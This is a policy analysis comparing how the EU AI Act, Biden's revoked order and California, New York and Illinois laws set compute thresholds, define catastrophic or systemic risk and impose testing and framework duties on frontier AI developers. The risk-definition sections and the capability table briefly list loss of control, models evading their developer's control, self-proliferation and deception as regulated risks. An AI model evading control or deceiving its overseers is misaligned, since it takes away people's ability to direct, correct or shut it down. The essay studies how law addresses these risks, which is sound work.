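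The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria, which include benchmark results, the number of parameters and the number of business users. A much lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP helps to decide whether a model counts as general-purpose. General-purpose models without systemic risk have lighter duties, such as documentation.

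California's SB 1047 set a threshold of 10^26 operations, the same figure as in Biden's order, as the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) noted. The bill also required the compute to cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. Its supporters argued in *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* that this would leave the vast majority of AI start-ups with little or nothing new to do.

In 2023 the compute and cost conditions covered roughly the same models, but as computing gets cheaper, a model can meet the first without meeting the second. If the price of an operation halves, $100 million buys 2 × 10^26 of them, and a model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 for $75 million is no longer covered. Anderljung and colleagues wanted the compute threshold to fall over time, whereas the cost condition would have made it rise in practice. According to Inside Global Tech, a state agency could have changed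 the compute figure from 2027, but not the cost figure, which was tied to inflation. Lowering the compute figure would therefore have brought in few additional models, since they would still have had to meet the cost condition.

The three state laws enacted so far, Illinois's SB 315, California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act, keep the threshold of 10^26 operations but drop the cost condition. All three apply their heavier duties only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

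| Text | Training compute | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Above 10^26; above 10^23 for mainly biological sequence data | None |
| EU AI Act | Above 10^25, as a presumption the developer can contest | The Commission can add models below the line |
| SB 1047, as passed in 2024 (vetoed) | Above 10^26 | Compute cost above $100 million |
| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Above 10^26 | Compute cost above $100 million |
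| SB 53, the amended RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | Above 10^26 | Developer's revenue above $500 million, for the heavier duties |

### Working out a model's compute

For most large language models a short formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Training compute is approximately C ≈ 6ND, where C is the compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of words, in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Reading the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working backwards through the network to find out how each parameter should change takes about four more.

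Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is nearly four times the EU threshold and a little over a third of the American one, so the same model is presumed to carry systemic risk under EU law but is not a frontier model under California law. Meta would have needed about 41 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26 operations with a model of that size.

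The formula suits "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. Developers can also start from the hardware, multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieved. One of the Commission's examples is a small model that took 370,000 chip-hours on H100s. At half the chips' top speed of 989 trillion operations per second, that comes to about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The Commission accepts estimates with errors of up to 30 per cent.

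Deciding which operations to count is harder. The Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. If a developer has a model write 100 practice answers and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100, unless the data are publicly accessible. It can leave out safety tests, failed experiments and the training of auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during training. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that California's figure includes the original training run plus later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, has become a large part of training, so a law that counted only the original run would soon have missed much of the compute.

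### Fine-tuned and modified models

When a developer continues to train its own model, the Commission treats the result as the same model and keeps adding up the compute. When another company modifies the model, the guidelines set the threshold for that company to take on duties of its own at a third of the compute used for the original. For Llama 3.1 405B, that is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, more than most models take to train. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, and the original is a model with systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP instead. The Commission concedes that few modifications are currently that large.

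SB 1047 set a fixed compute threshold for fine-tuning, whereas the EU uses a proportion. The bill as passed covered anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million, according to the text in ETO AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*. A California Assembly committee's analysis of an earlier version gives only the compute figure, so the cost condition was added later. SB 53 exempts more of the companies that build on other people's models, because it defines a frontier developer as one that has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations.

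Under these rules, a modification counts for more the more computing power it uses. That is reasonable for new capabilities but wrong for safeguards, because a user with the weights can train away a model's refusals using a tiny fraction of the original compute. The laws make the original developer responsible for considering that problem before releasing the weights.

Anderljung and colleagues worried about a related gap, in which one company openly releases a model just below the threshold and another trains it past that point. This can still happen under the EU's guidelines. Suppose the first company uses 9 × 10^24 FLOP and the second adds 2 × 10^24. The total is above 10^25, but the second company has added less than a third of the original model's compute, so it would not normally count as the model's provider. The 2023 paper suggested minimal requirements for open models one or two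 orders of magnitude below the threshold. The EU does impose some duties from 10^23 FLOP, two orders of magnitude below the threshold, but it exempts free and open-source models from most of them, which is close to the opposite of the paper's suggestion.

### Is compute a good measure of danger?

The Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for a model's generality and capabilities, and nobody involved claims that it is exact. The Commission uses it because it combines model size and the amount of data in a single number that developers can estimate fairly easily. The case against it has become stronger since 2023, for several reasons.

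Algorithms have kept improving, as Anderljung and colleagues expected, but none of the laws contains their formula for lowering the threshold. The EU Act instead requires the Commission to amend the Act's thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend changes to the definitions every year from 2027, but the legislature would have to pass them.

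Developers have also found that a model gives better answers if it computes for longer before replying. Because of this, Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute that estimates the compute behind published models, could not work out the training compute of OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 from their benchmark scores. No threshold counts the computation a model does before replying. The EU and California do count the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason at length, but this only partly solves the problem. Two models with equal training compute can now differ greatly in ability, depending on how much computation a user devotes to each question.

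Distillation is a more direct way to stay below a compute threshold. A developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one, and the small model gains much of the large one's ability with far less compute. The Commission's guidelines count the compute used to produce the answers, if they are not public, but not the compute used to train the large model. New York's legislature addressed this in the RAISE Act as passed in June 2025, which also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute cost more than $5 million. The amended law follows California's definition instead.

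The hardest case for a computing threshold is a small model built for a dangerous speciality. Newsom raised this problem when he vetoed SB 1047, and Anderljung and colleagues had partly accepted it in their 2023 paper. They deliberately left narrow models, such as one that searches for toxic compounds, out of their definition because they thought more targeted rules would suit these better. Biden's executive order included one such rule, a threshold of 10^23 operations for biological models. The state laws have no equivalent, and the EU's extra duties apply only to general-purpose models, so revoking the order removed the only threshold in this group of laws aimed at specialised biology models.

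Using compute only as a first filter, as the California expert report proposes, works well for large harmless models. Their developers do some unnecessary work, and in the EU they can ask for an exemption. The filter works much less well for small dangerous models, because they fall below the threshold. The EU can still cover a general-purpose model below the threshold by designating it, while SB 53 gives California no such power. A legislature that relies on compute needs another way to cover dangerous models, so the EU's approach is better in this respect.

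### How many models are above each line

Epoch AI lists 33 models published through about mid-2025 that it estimates took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. They include GPT-4, several versions of Claude and Gemini, Mistral Large and models from China and Saudi Arabia. Another 22 were probably below that threshold, but Epoch could not rule them out.

Far fewer had passed 10^26. The first in Epoch's data was Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, a month after Trump revoked Biden's order, so no model known to have passed the order's main threshold came out while it was in force. Epoch puts Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 and gives a speculative estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Epoch AI's overview of its findings lists Grok 4's training run as the largest known, at about 5 × 10^26.

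These counts are uncertain because companies increasingly withhold the inputs. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that developers of the most capable systems now often don't disclose parameter counts (N) or dataset sizes (D). Where Epoch has to infer compute from benchmark scores, its estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Its estimate for GPT-4.5, for example, is 6.4 × 10^25, close enough to the American threshold that an outsider cannot tell which side the model is on. OpenAI can tell, but a regulator would need the company's records to check.

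Training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, it grows from the European threshold to the American one in less than a year and a half. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives a middle projection of about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 (with scenarios ranging from 10 to 80) and more than 200 by 2030. Epoch concluded that regulators would have to raise a fixed threshold over time or cope with a great many models.

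### Should the line go up or down?

In Europe, the pressure has been to raise the threshold. Bertuzzi reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025) that France and Germany wanted a higher figure to reduce the burden on their own companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio also supported revising it. In February 2026, the Commission's priorities for the year included a review of the threshold but not work on the criteria for systemic risk, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). This order is odd because a higher threshold would leave more models to be covered by designation, which depends on those criteria.

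Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April the Commission had still not committed to changing the threshold, although tens of models were expected to pass it within months. In September 2026, Article 51 still set it at 10^25.

Anderljung and colleagues had proposed moving the figure in the other direction. The disagreement is partly about the threshold's purpose. A threshold meant to identify models that could help someone build a weapon should fall, because better algorithms let developers reach that capability with less compute, while one meant to identify the leading models of the day should rise as those models use more compute. The EU's definition is of the second kind. It compares each model with the most advanced ones, and the Commission says it does not mean a fixed level of capability. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP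 was close to the most advanced in 2023 and is well behind them now, so its developer has a better case for an exemption than it would have had then, even if the model is no less dangerous.

Raising the threshold makes sense for a regulator with limited staff, which should spend its time on models with abilities nobody has seen before. But it would also exempt models that still have dangerous capabilities, and attackers can use an older model if it is good enough.

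### From large models to rich companies

The $500 million revenue test changes which developers carry the heavier duties. A start-up might have raised $2 billion, spend $150 million on training a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and earn $100 million a year. SB 1047 would have covered it in full, as would the RAISE Act in its June 2025 form, because both set thresholds for the developer's spending. The EU Act covers it too. Under the three enacted state laws, it is a frontier developer with only the lighter duties, although its model is as dangerous as it would be if Google owned it.

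Revenue still has advantages over compute as a threshold. It appears in a company's accounts, so nobody has to estimate it or argue about cloud prices. It is also a better guide to which companies can afford a compliance department. A revenue threshold protects academic groups and small firms, though New York exempts academic research separately, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Most of the companies that can pay for the largest training runs already earn far more than $500 million.

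The revenue test is most likely to miss a new company that catches up quickly. California counts revenue from the previous calendar year, including that of affiliated companies, so a developer whose sales rise sharply with its first powerful model can launch that model without facing the heavier duties. Its safety staff and procedures are also likely to be least developed at that point.

The revenue test doesn't fix the weaknesses of the compute threshold, because a developer has to meet both. A company with $100 billion in sales that trains only models below 10^26 operations has no duties under these laws, however capable the models are. California's legislature acknowledged this gap in the findings at the start of SB 53, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). It wrote that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant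 catastrophic risk, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

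## Which harms count: from lists of capabilities to legal definitions

Once a model is above the threshold, its developer needs to know which harms to look for. In 2023, Shevlane and colleagues listed nine capabilities and set the scale of harm at tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. They also included harms not measured in deaths or dollars, such as a war between states, a significant erosion of public discourse, or the widespread disempowerment of governments and the public.

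Tests measure what a model can do. Predicting whether those capabilities would cause harm in the world requires assumptions about who would use the model, what safeguards they would face and how well their targets could defend themselves.

Biden's executive order still focused mainly on capabilities. It defined a dual-use foundation model as one that performs very well, or could easily be modified to perform very well, at tasks posing "a serious risk to security, national economic security, national public health or safety". It gave weapons, cyber operations and evading human control as examples, but set no minimum number of deaths or dollar amount of damage. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards. Later texts define the harm itself, in two very different ways.

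### Systemic risk in the EU

The AI Act uses the term "systemic risk", which the European Commission's *Article 3* defines by three conditions. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to "public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, or the society as a whole". It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, which runs from the model to the products that other companies build on it. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of financial damage.

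The term "systemic risk" comes from finance, where it describes the risk that one institution's failure will bring down others. Carey (2025) points out in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the AI Act extends the term to cover harm that arises when a model interacts with society, such as damage to democratic processes.

Recitals, the numbered paragraphs before an EU law's articles, help courts interpret the law but create no duties of their own. The European Commission's *Recital 110* gives a long list of examples. Some are close to those in the 2023 papers, such as lower barriers to building weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, and models that copy themselves or train other models. Others go well beyond those papers, including harmful bias, loss of privacy and the spread of illegal or false content. The last example on the list is a chain reaction that could affect "an entire city".

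The Code turns this into something a company can work through. In the AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025), signatories commit to identifying the systemic risks of each model and writing scenarios for each risk. They must always consider four:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model
- cyber offence
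- harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of what large populations or important decision-makers believe or do

These four are a minimum. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), signatories must also compile an inventory of other possible risks, drawing on incident reports and official guidance, and work out which are systemic. A company that has not signed, such as Meta, has no agreed list and must interpret the Act's definition for itself.

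### Critical harm and catastrophic risk in the states

American legislators used numbers to define which harms count. The vetoed SB 1047 and the June 2025 RAISE Act called these harms "critical harm", while the three enacted laws use the term "catastrophic risk".

| Text | People | Money | Link to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, as passed in 2024 (vetoed) | "Mass casualties", with no figure | At least $500 million | Caused or materially enabled |
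| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | 100 or more dead or seriously injured | At least $1 billion | Caused or materially enabled |
| SB 53, the amended RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | Materially contributed to, in a single incident |

These figures are hundreds of times lower than those of Shevlane and colleagues. But a harm that reaches the figure counts only if it comes about in one of the ways the law lists, and that list has become shorter in some important respects.

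California's SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons that caused mass casualties. It also covered cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that a model carried out or gave "precise instructions" for, and serious crimes that a model committed with limited human supervision. A catch-all covered "other grave harms to public safety and security" of comparable severity.

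The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (RAISE, June 2025) kept only the entries for weapons and crimes, and it counted crimes only if the model acted with "no meaningful human intervention". It dropped the catch-all and the separate entry for cyberattacks.

SB 53 lists three cases. In the first, the model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing one of the same four kinds of weapon. In the second, it acts without meaningful human oversight, and its conduct is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. In the third, it evades the control of its developer or user. An earlier version of the bill set the casualty threshold at more than 100 people, according to a California Assembly committee's analysis, so the legislature made the law somewhat broader by lowering the threshold before passing it.

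New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* copy this definition almost word for word. New York's act specifies that a fall in share value does not count as damage to property. The law firm Davis Polk's summary of the amended New York act uses wording from the older version, "at least" $1 billion and "caused or materially enabled". The amended text uses "more than" and "materially contribute".

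### Causes and exclusions

A model rarely does harm alone, so each definition has to specify how much the model must contribute for the harm to count. "Materially contribute" seems easier to meet than "caused or materially enabled", since a model can contribute to an attack that would have been possible without it.

The June 2025 RAISE text had a much stricter condition for harm that another person inflicts. Such harm counted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it, reasonable precautions could have prevented or reduced it, and the person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a "probable consequence" of those activities. The last requirement could have excluded most terrorism. A developer can foresee that somebody might use its model to build a weapon, but it could nearly always argue that this was improbable. The amended law has no such clause.

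SB 1047 and the enacted laws exclude information that people can get elsewhere, following the 2023 idea that a test should measure what a model adds to existing risk. SB 1047 excluded information that an ordinary person could reasonably obtain from sources other than a covered model, and those sources could include a smaller AI model below the threshold. SB 53 requires a source "other than a foundation model", so a developer cannot rely on the same information being available from another company's foundation model. The information must also be available "in a substantially similar form". If a model combines fragments from forty scientific papers into a working protocol, the papers being public probably doesn't help the developer.

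The enacted state laws also exclude lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. The EU definition has no list of exclusions, but it requires that a risk be specific to high-impact capabilities, which can exclude some of the same risks. A risk that a much weaker model also poses is hard to call specific to the most advanced ones.

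### A loss of $700 million

Suppose a developer foresees that its model, working as an agent without supervision, could break into the control systems of an electricity company in California. The attack would cause $700 million in damage but injure nobody.

Under SB 1047, this cyberattack is a critical harm because it targets critical infrastructure and causes more than $500 million in damage. It is not a critical harm under the June 2025 RAISE Act, even if the company is in New York, or a catastrophic risk under the three enacted laws. Under the executive order, the test would have been whether the model was good enough at such attacks to pose a serious risk, regardless of the sum.

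If the company is in Europe, whether the attack counts depends on its wider effects. A blackout that stops factories in several countries would probably count as a significant impact on the EU market, while a loss confined to one firm might not. Either way, a signatory of the Code would have to consider the attack when assessing cyber offence.

Real forecasts span a range. If a developer's best estimate of an attack's damage is $700 million but the attack could plausibly cost $1.5 billion, SB 53 may well apply, because its definition covers a "foreseeable and material risk" of exceeding the threshold. A developer must therefore show that the worst plausible case is below $1 billion to stay outside the definition, which is much harder than showing that the average is.

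Small changes to the facts give odd results. If the model causes two separate attacks that each do $700 million in damage, the total is $1.4 billion, but SB 53 counts only damage from a single incident. SB 1047 expressly included a "series of cyberattacks". If the $700 million is instead the cost of cleaning up after a biological attack that injures nobody, SB 1047's entry for weapons would not have applied, because it required mass casualties, and the attack could have counted only under the bill's catch-all.

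The most important change to the scenario is to put a person in charge. Suppose a criminal asks the model for help at every step, carries out the attack personally and does $2 billion of damage. SB 1047 would have covered this if the model's instructions were precise. SB 53 does not appear to cover it, although the damage is twice its threshold, because its cyberattack provision requires conduct with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The law does not define "meaningful", so a court might still apply the provision to a criminal who names a target and leaves an AI agent to do the rest. The provision does not cover an expert hacker who uses the model as an assistant.

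### What became of the nine capabilities

| Capability in 2023 | Executive Order 14110 | EU Act and Code | SB 53, the amended RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons acquisition | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | The same four kinds | The same four kinds |
| Cyber-offense | Yes | Yes | Only attacks without meaningful human oversight |
| Persuasion and manipulation | No | Yes, as harmful manipulation | No |
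| Deception | As a means of evading control | Within manipulation and loss of control | No entry in the definition of catastrophic risk |
| Self-proliferation | Within evasion of control | Within loss of control | Within evasion of control |
| AI development | No | In Recital 110, as models training other models | No |
| Situational awareness | No | As a contributing capability | No |
| Long-horizon planning | No | As a contributing capability | No |
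| Political strategy | No | No separate entry | No |

Every text covers weapons and cyberattacks in some form, but the legal entry for weapons is narrower than the original by Shevlane and colleagues, which included gaining access to existing weapons systems and making discoveries that lead to new kinds of weapon. A model that helped design a devastating conventional weapon would not fall under the weapons entry in any of the state definitions.

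Legislators came closer to covering AI development than the table suggests. SB 1047 would have required developers to explain how their tests addressed the possibility that someone could use a model to create another dangerous one, and the June 2025 version of the RAISE Act had a similar requirement. Neither requirement became law.

The Code does not list long-horizon planning or situational awareness among its four risks, but includes them among the capabilities that can contribute to a risk. This seems right for planning, because the ability to organise a long project is useful to almost everyone and becomes dangerous when the project is, say, an attack on a water system. The omission of political strategy is more serious. The closest listed risk is harmful manipulation, but a model could help a small group take power by advising it on alliances and timing, without manipulating the public.

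### Narrow or wide?

Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contrasts the catastrophic risks covered by SB 53 with more immediate ones such as bias, misinformation and privacy. There are good reasons for a law on testing to leave the latter out. Other laws already deal with discrimination and personal data. Model tests also provide less information about some broad social harms, which is why Shevlane and colleagues left "structural" risks out of their programme. With a short list, developers know what to assess and courts can decide whether they did. Because the three state definitions match, one assessment can serve for all of them. This supports the view in DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) that a de facto national standard is emerging.

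Carey's criticism of the EU's open definition of "systemic risk" supports the same conclusion. The definition was meant to be flexible, but Carey argues that it turns scientific uncertainty about AI into legal uncertainty and leaves private companies to decide much of what the term means. One classification of these risks, by Uuk and colleagues, has thirteen categories and fifty contributing factors. With so many to choose from, a company can pick the ones it finds convenient.

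One argument for a wider definition is that it can cover serious harms that involve no deaths or property damage. If a model helped a government deceive enough voters to decide an election, the harm would be enormous, but it would not count toward the numerical thresholds in the American laws. A wider definition also covers harm spread over thousands of small incidents, such as frauds against individual pensioners, and dangers that nobody foresaw when the law was written.

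Carey's objection is strongest when the Act is read alone. The Code partly resolves it by setting four risks that no signatory may skip, while allowing for others. This is better than either a closed list or an open definition, although companies still have much discretion over any other risks.

The states could keep their numbers and still close the largest gap by covering cyberattacks that people carry out with a model's help. Manipulation is hard to define, and any US rule about it would raise free speech questions. Both problems are smaller for these cyberattacks, and California's legislature had already found workable wording for them in 2024.

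## The duty to test a model, and the duty to describe one's testing

The 2023 papers proposed that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. Lawmakers have turned that idea into three duties. Under a reporting duty, a developer must report the results of any tests it has run. Under a testing duty, it must run tests. Under a framework duty, it must publish how it assesses its models and then follow the published process. A developer that has tested nothing breaks a testing duty but may well satisfy a reporting duty. Whether it breaks a framework duty depends largely on what it promised to do.

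### Reporting results: the executive order

Section 4.2 of Biden's order instructed the Commerce Department to collect information from companies developing or intending to develop dual-use foundation models. The companies had to report their training plans, who held the model weights, how the weights were protected, and how the models performed in red-team tests. NIST was to write guidance for those tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of "any red-team testing that the company has conducted" on help with biological weapons, finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, using software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. They also had to describe the safety measures they had taken.

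The order covered the results of "any" testing a company had done, so a company that had never checked whether its model could help make a pathogen had nothing to report on that subject and broke no rule. A company that looked hard and found a problem had to tell the government. The order gave officials information they would otherwise have lacked, but it imposed more duties on companies that tested carefully than on those that didn't.

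The legal basis partly explains this. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act lets the president gather information from industry, but it is a weak basis for ordering a company to carry out experiments. The Commerce Department has long used it to survey suppliers that matter for defence. A company that wilfully refuses to answer risks a fine of up to $10,000, and the person responsible risks up to a year in prison.

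After a pilot survey, the department proposed a permanent rule in September 2024. Each quarter, a company would report whether it planned, within the next six months, to conduct a training run above 10^26 operations or acquire a very large computing cluster. The department would then send questions, including some about red-team results, and the company would have 30 days to answer. Officials expected the rule to affect at most 15 companies.

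The rule was still a proposal when Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Three days later he told agencies to review what they had done under the order and to suspend or rescind anything that conflicted with his policy. The revocation removed the instruction to collect test results, which ended the only federal duty to hand them over.

### Running tests: the EU AI Act

*Article 55* of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to test those models. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* dates the duty from 2 August 2025. Paragraph 1(a) is a single sentence, and nearly every phrase in it affects what a developer has to do.

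The developer must "perform model evaluation", so studying only the products that customers build on the model is not enough. The evaluation must use "standardised protocols and tools". A protocol is a written test procedure that specifies which tasks the model gets, how many attempts it has, what tools it can use and how graders score its answers. If the protocol is standardised, another laboratory can repeat the test and compare the results.

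The protocols and tools must also reflect "the state of the art", so the standard rises as methods improve. A multiple-choice quiz on virology might have been a respectable test in 2023, but it is a poor one once evaluators can measure how well a model helps someone fix a failed laboratory experiment.

"Standardised" and "state of the art" are hard to satisfy together, because there is usually no agreement yet on the newest methods. Anderljung and colleagues had called the lack of standardisation a weakness of the whole field. The most workable reading is that a developer should use an agreed protocol where a good one exists, and otherwise use the best method available and document it. European standards bodies may eventually settle the details. Until then, developers can rely on the Code, which has its own requirements for test quality. A company that has not signed the Code must show the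 Commission that it complies by other adequate means.

The evaluation must include "conducting and documenting adversarial testing", so a developer that runs only benchmarks does not comply. The testing must aim to identify and mitigate systemic risks. A red team that only tried to provoke rude answers would not meet that condition.

Paragraph 1(b) is wider, requiring developers to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources", whether the risks arise from the model's development, release or use. This covers risks that no test of the model can measure, such as weak security that lets a thief copy it during training. Because the duty extends to "possible" risks, a developer cannot ignore one just because it seems unlikely.

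Annex XI of the Act lists what the developer must document. For models with systemic risk, this includes a detailed description of the evaluation strategies, with the results, criteria, metrics and method for identifying limitations. The developer must also describe its internal or external adversarial testing "where applicable". Because Article 55 already makes adversarial testing compulsory, that qualifier more plausibly refers to the choice between internal and external testers than to an exemption. The AI Office can request these documents, but the public cannot.

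### California's abandoned testing duty

SB 1047, as the legislature passed it in 2024, came close to the European duty. Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to write a protocol that included a procedure for testing whether the model, or a modified version of it, posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Before releasing the model, or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, the developer would have had to assess whether it was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling such harm. The developer would also have had to record the specific tests and their results in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests.

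SB 1047 did not specify a test. Its standard was "reasonable care", which American courts apply to everything from driving to surgery. Following industry practice usually helps to show reasonable care, but does not prove it. In a 1932 case about tugboats that lost their barges in a storm, the owners argued that few tugs carried radios to receive weather reports. The court held them liable anyway, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. Under the bill, a court could likewise have found that a weak test fell short of reasonable care, even if every AI company used it.

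New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025, had a similar requirement to keep records detailed enough for tests to be repeated, but none of the three enacted state laws has such a requirement. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, calls the bill "much narrower than its predecessor" and its approach "very light-touch".

### Publishing a method: the three state laws

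SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework, in the text reproduced by ETO AGORA. The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects. Those closest to testing are:

- the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it assesses them
- the safeguards it applies in response to those assessments
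- its review of the assessments when it decides whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company
- its use of third parties to assess risks and safeguards

A second document, the transparency report, accompanies each new model. Large developers use it to summarise the catastrophic-risk assessments they made under their frameworks, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. Smaller frontier developers publish only basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and supported languages.

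The amended New York law and the Illinois law follow the same plan. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, says New York's framework clause uses the same language as California's. That is nearly right, but the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* requires a description "in detail" of how the developer "handles" each subject, while California's law requires a description of how the developer "approaches" it.

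| State | What the framework must describe | Duty begins | Notable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | How the developer "approaches" ten subjects | January 2026 | None: the model for the others |
| New York | "In detail", how it "handles" the same ten | January 2027 | A state office can require further publication |
| Illinois | How it "approaches" the same ten | January 2028 | Machine-readable summaries and a yearly compliance audit |

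The Illinois Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, a year before its framework duty does, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

### What if the framework promises little?

None of these laws requires a developer to run any particular test. The framework and report clauses refer to assessments and do not contain the word "test". A developer could in principle assess a new model without testing it, by reasoning from an earlier model's results.

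Suppose two companies are about to release similar models. In its framework, the first company promises that outside chemists will spend three weeks trying to get weapons advice from every new model. The second promises an assessment by "appropriate methods". Both then test their models only with a multiple-choice quiz. The first company has broken California law because it did not follow its framework. The second has probably complied, although its model is just as poorly tested. Both would fall short of Article 55, which requires adversarial testing, because a quiz does not qualify.

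A company that describes its testing vaguely still faces some limits. It must cover all ten subjects, so it cannot leave out its thresholds. The phrase "appropriate methods" may also be too vague to meet New York's requirement of detail. The company must summarise the assessment in its transparency report, which would let readers see how thin it was. All three laws also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. They excuse statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, but a company would struggle to show that it was reasonable to call a model safe without having checked.

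However, the company with the strict framework can easily avoid its promise by deleting it. After a material change, a developer has 30 days to publish the new framework with a justification. No agency has to approve the change, and the laws set no standard for the justification. If the developer releases the model within those 30 days, the public may learn about the weaker rules only after the release.

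In New York, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, and a developer's failure to follow its own framework counts as a violation. These penalties give developers a reason to keep the commitments in their frameworks, but also a reason to make fewer commitments and word them loosely.

### What developers have published

The leading developers have promised more than the laws demand. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collects every available public version of twelve developers' safety frameworks. Each framework names the capability levels at which the company would act and promises tests to detect them. So the second company above is an extreme case, at least for now.

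Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria from risk management in other dangerous industries and gave them between 8 and 35 per cent. The scores are low partly because the criteria are demanding and come from industries with decades of practice. But companies generally failed to state how much risk they would tolerate or at what capability level they would pause development, the two things a reader would most need to know to predict what a company will do with a bad test result.

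Zhu then compared successive versions from seven developers, tracing 710 commitments through twelve revisions. Three quarters of the material changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. Developers gave some explanation for eight of the revisions. Those explanations gave no sign of 30 per cent of the material changes in the eight revisions, and for another 34 per cent they indicated only the general kind of commitment that had changed. Developers also disclosed less about the commitments they weakened than about those they strengthened.

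Some of the changes directly affect testing. Google DeepMind had a threshold for models that speed up AI research, and gave doubling the 2020–2024 pace as an example. The later version refers only to "historical rates", though the announcement described the capability levels as "sharpened". An outsider could have tried to check a doubling, but the new wording leaves far more to the company's judgement. OpenAI had committed to keep enabling external research and government access. Only a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation remains, and OpenAI's twelve-item list of changes does not include this one.

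The three-quarters figure leaves out 173 commitments that developers added. If these are included, weakenings are slightly under half of all material changes. A weaker commitment is not always a worse one, since a company may drop a test that is no longer informative. Zhu relied on language models for much of the coding, and no second person coded the texts independently. The finding that many changes go unexplained is more reliable than the exact percentages, because it held when different models repeated the work.

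California's duty to justify changes took effect in January 2026, but there is no sign yet that it has made revisions easier to follow. Developers failed to clearly identify 60 per cent of the changes in three earlier revisions and 67 per cent in five later ones, though eight revisions are too few to show a trend. xAI published no explanation for any of its four revisions, including one in June 2026 with 44 material changes. That alone does not establish a violation, because the statutory test is whether the modification to the framework as a whole is material, while the study counts changes to single commitments.

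A company can also keep its legal promises separate from its voluntary ones. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy, and California may not be able to enforce every promise in the scaling policy. The compliance framework lists the changes across its four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but Anthropic has withdrawn the three earlier texts, so outsiders cannot check the list.

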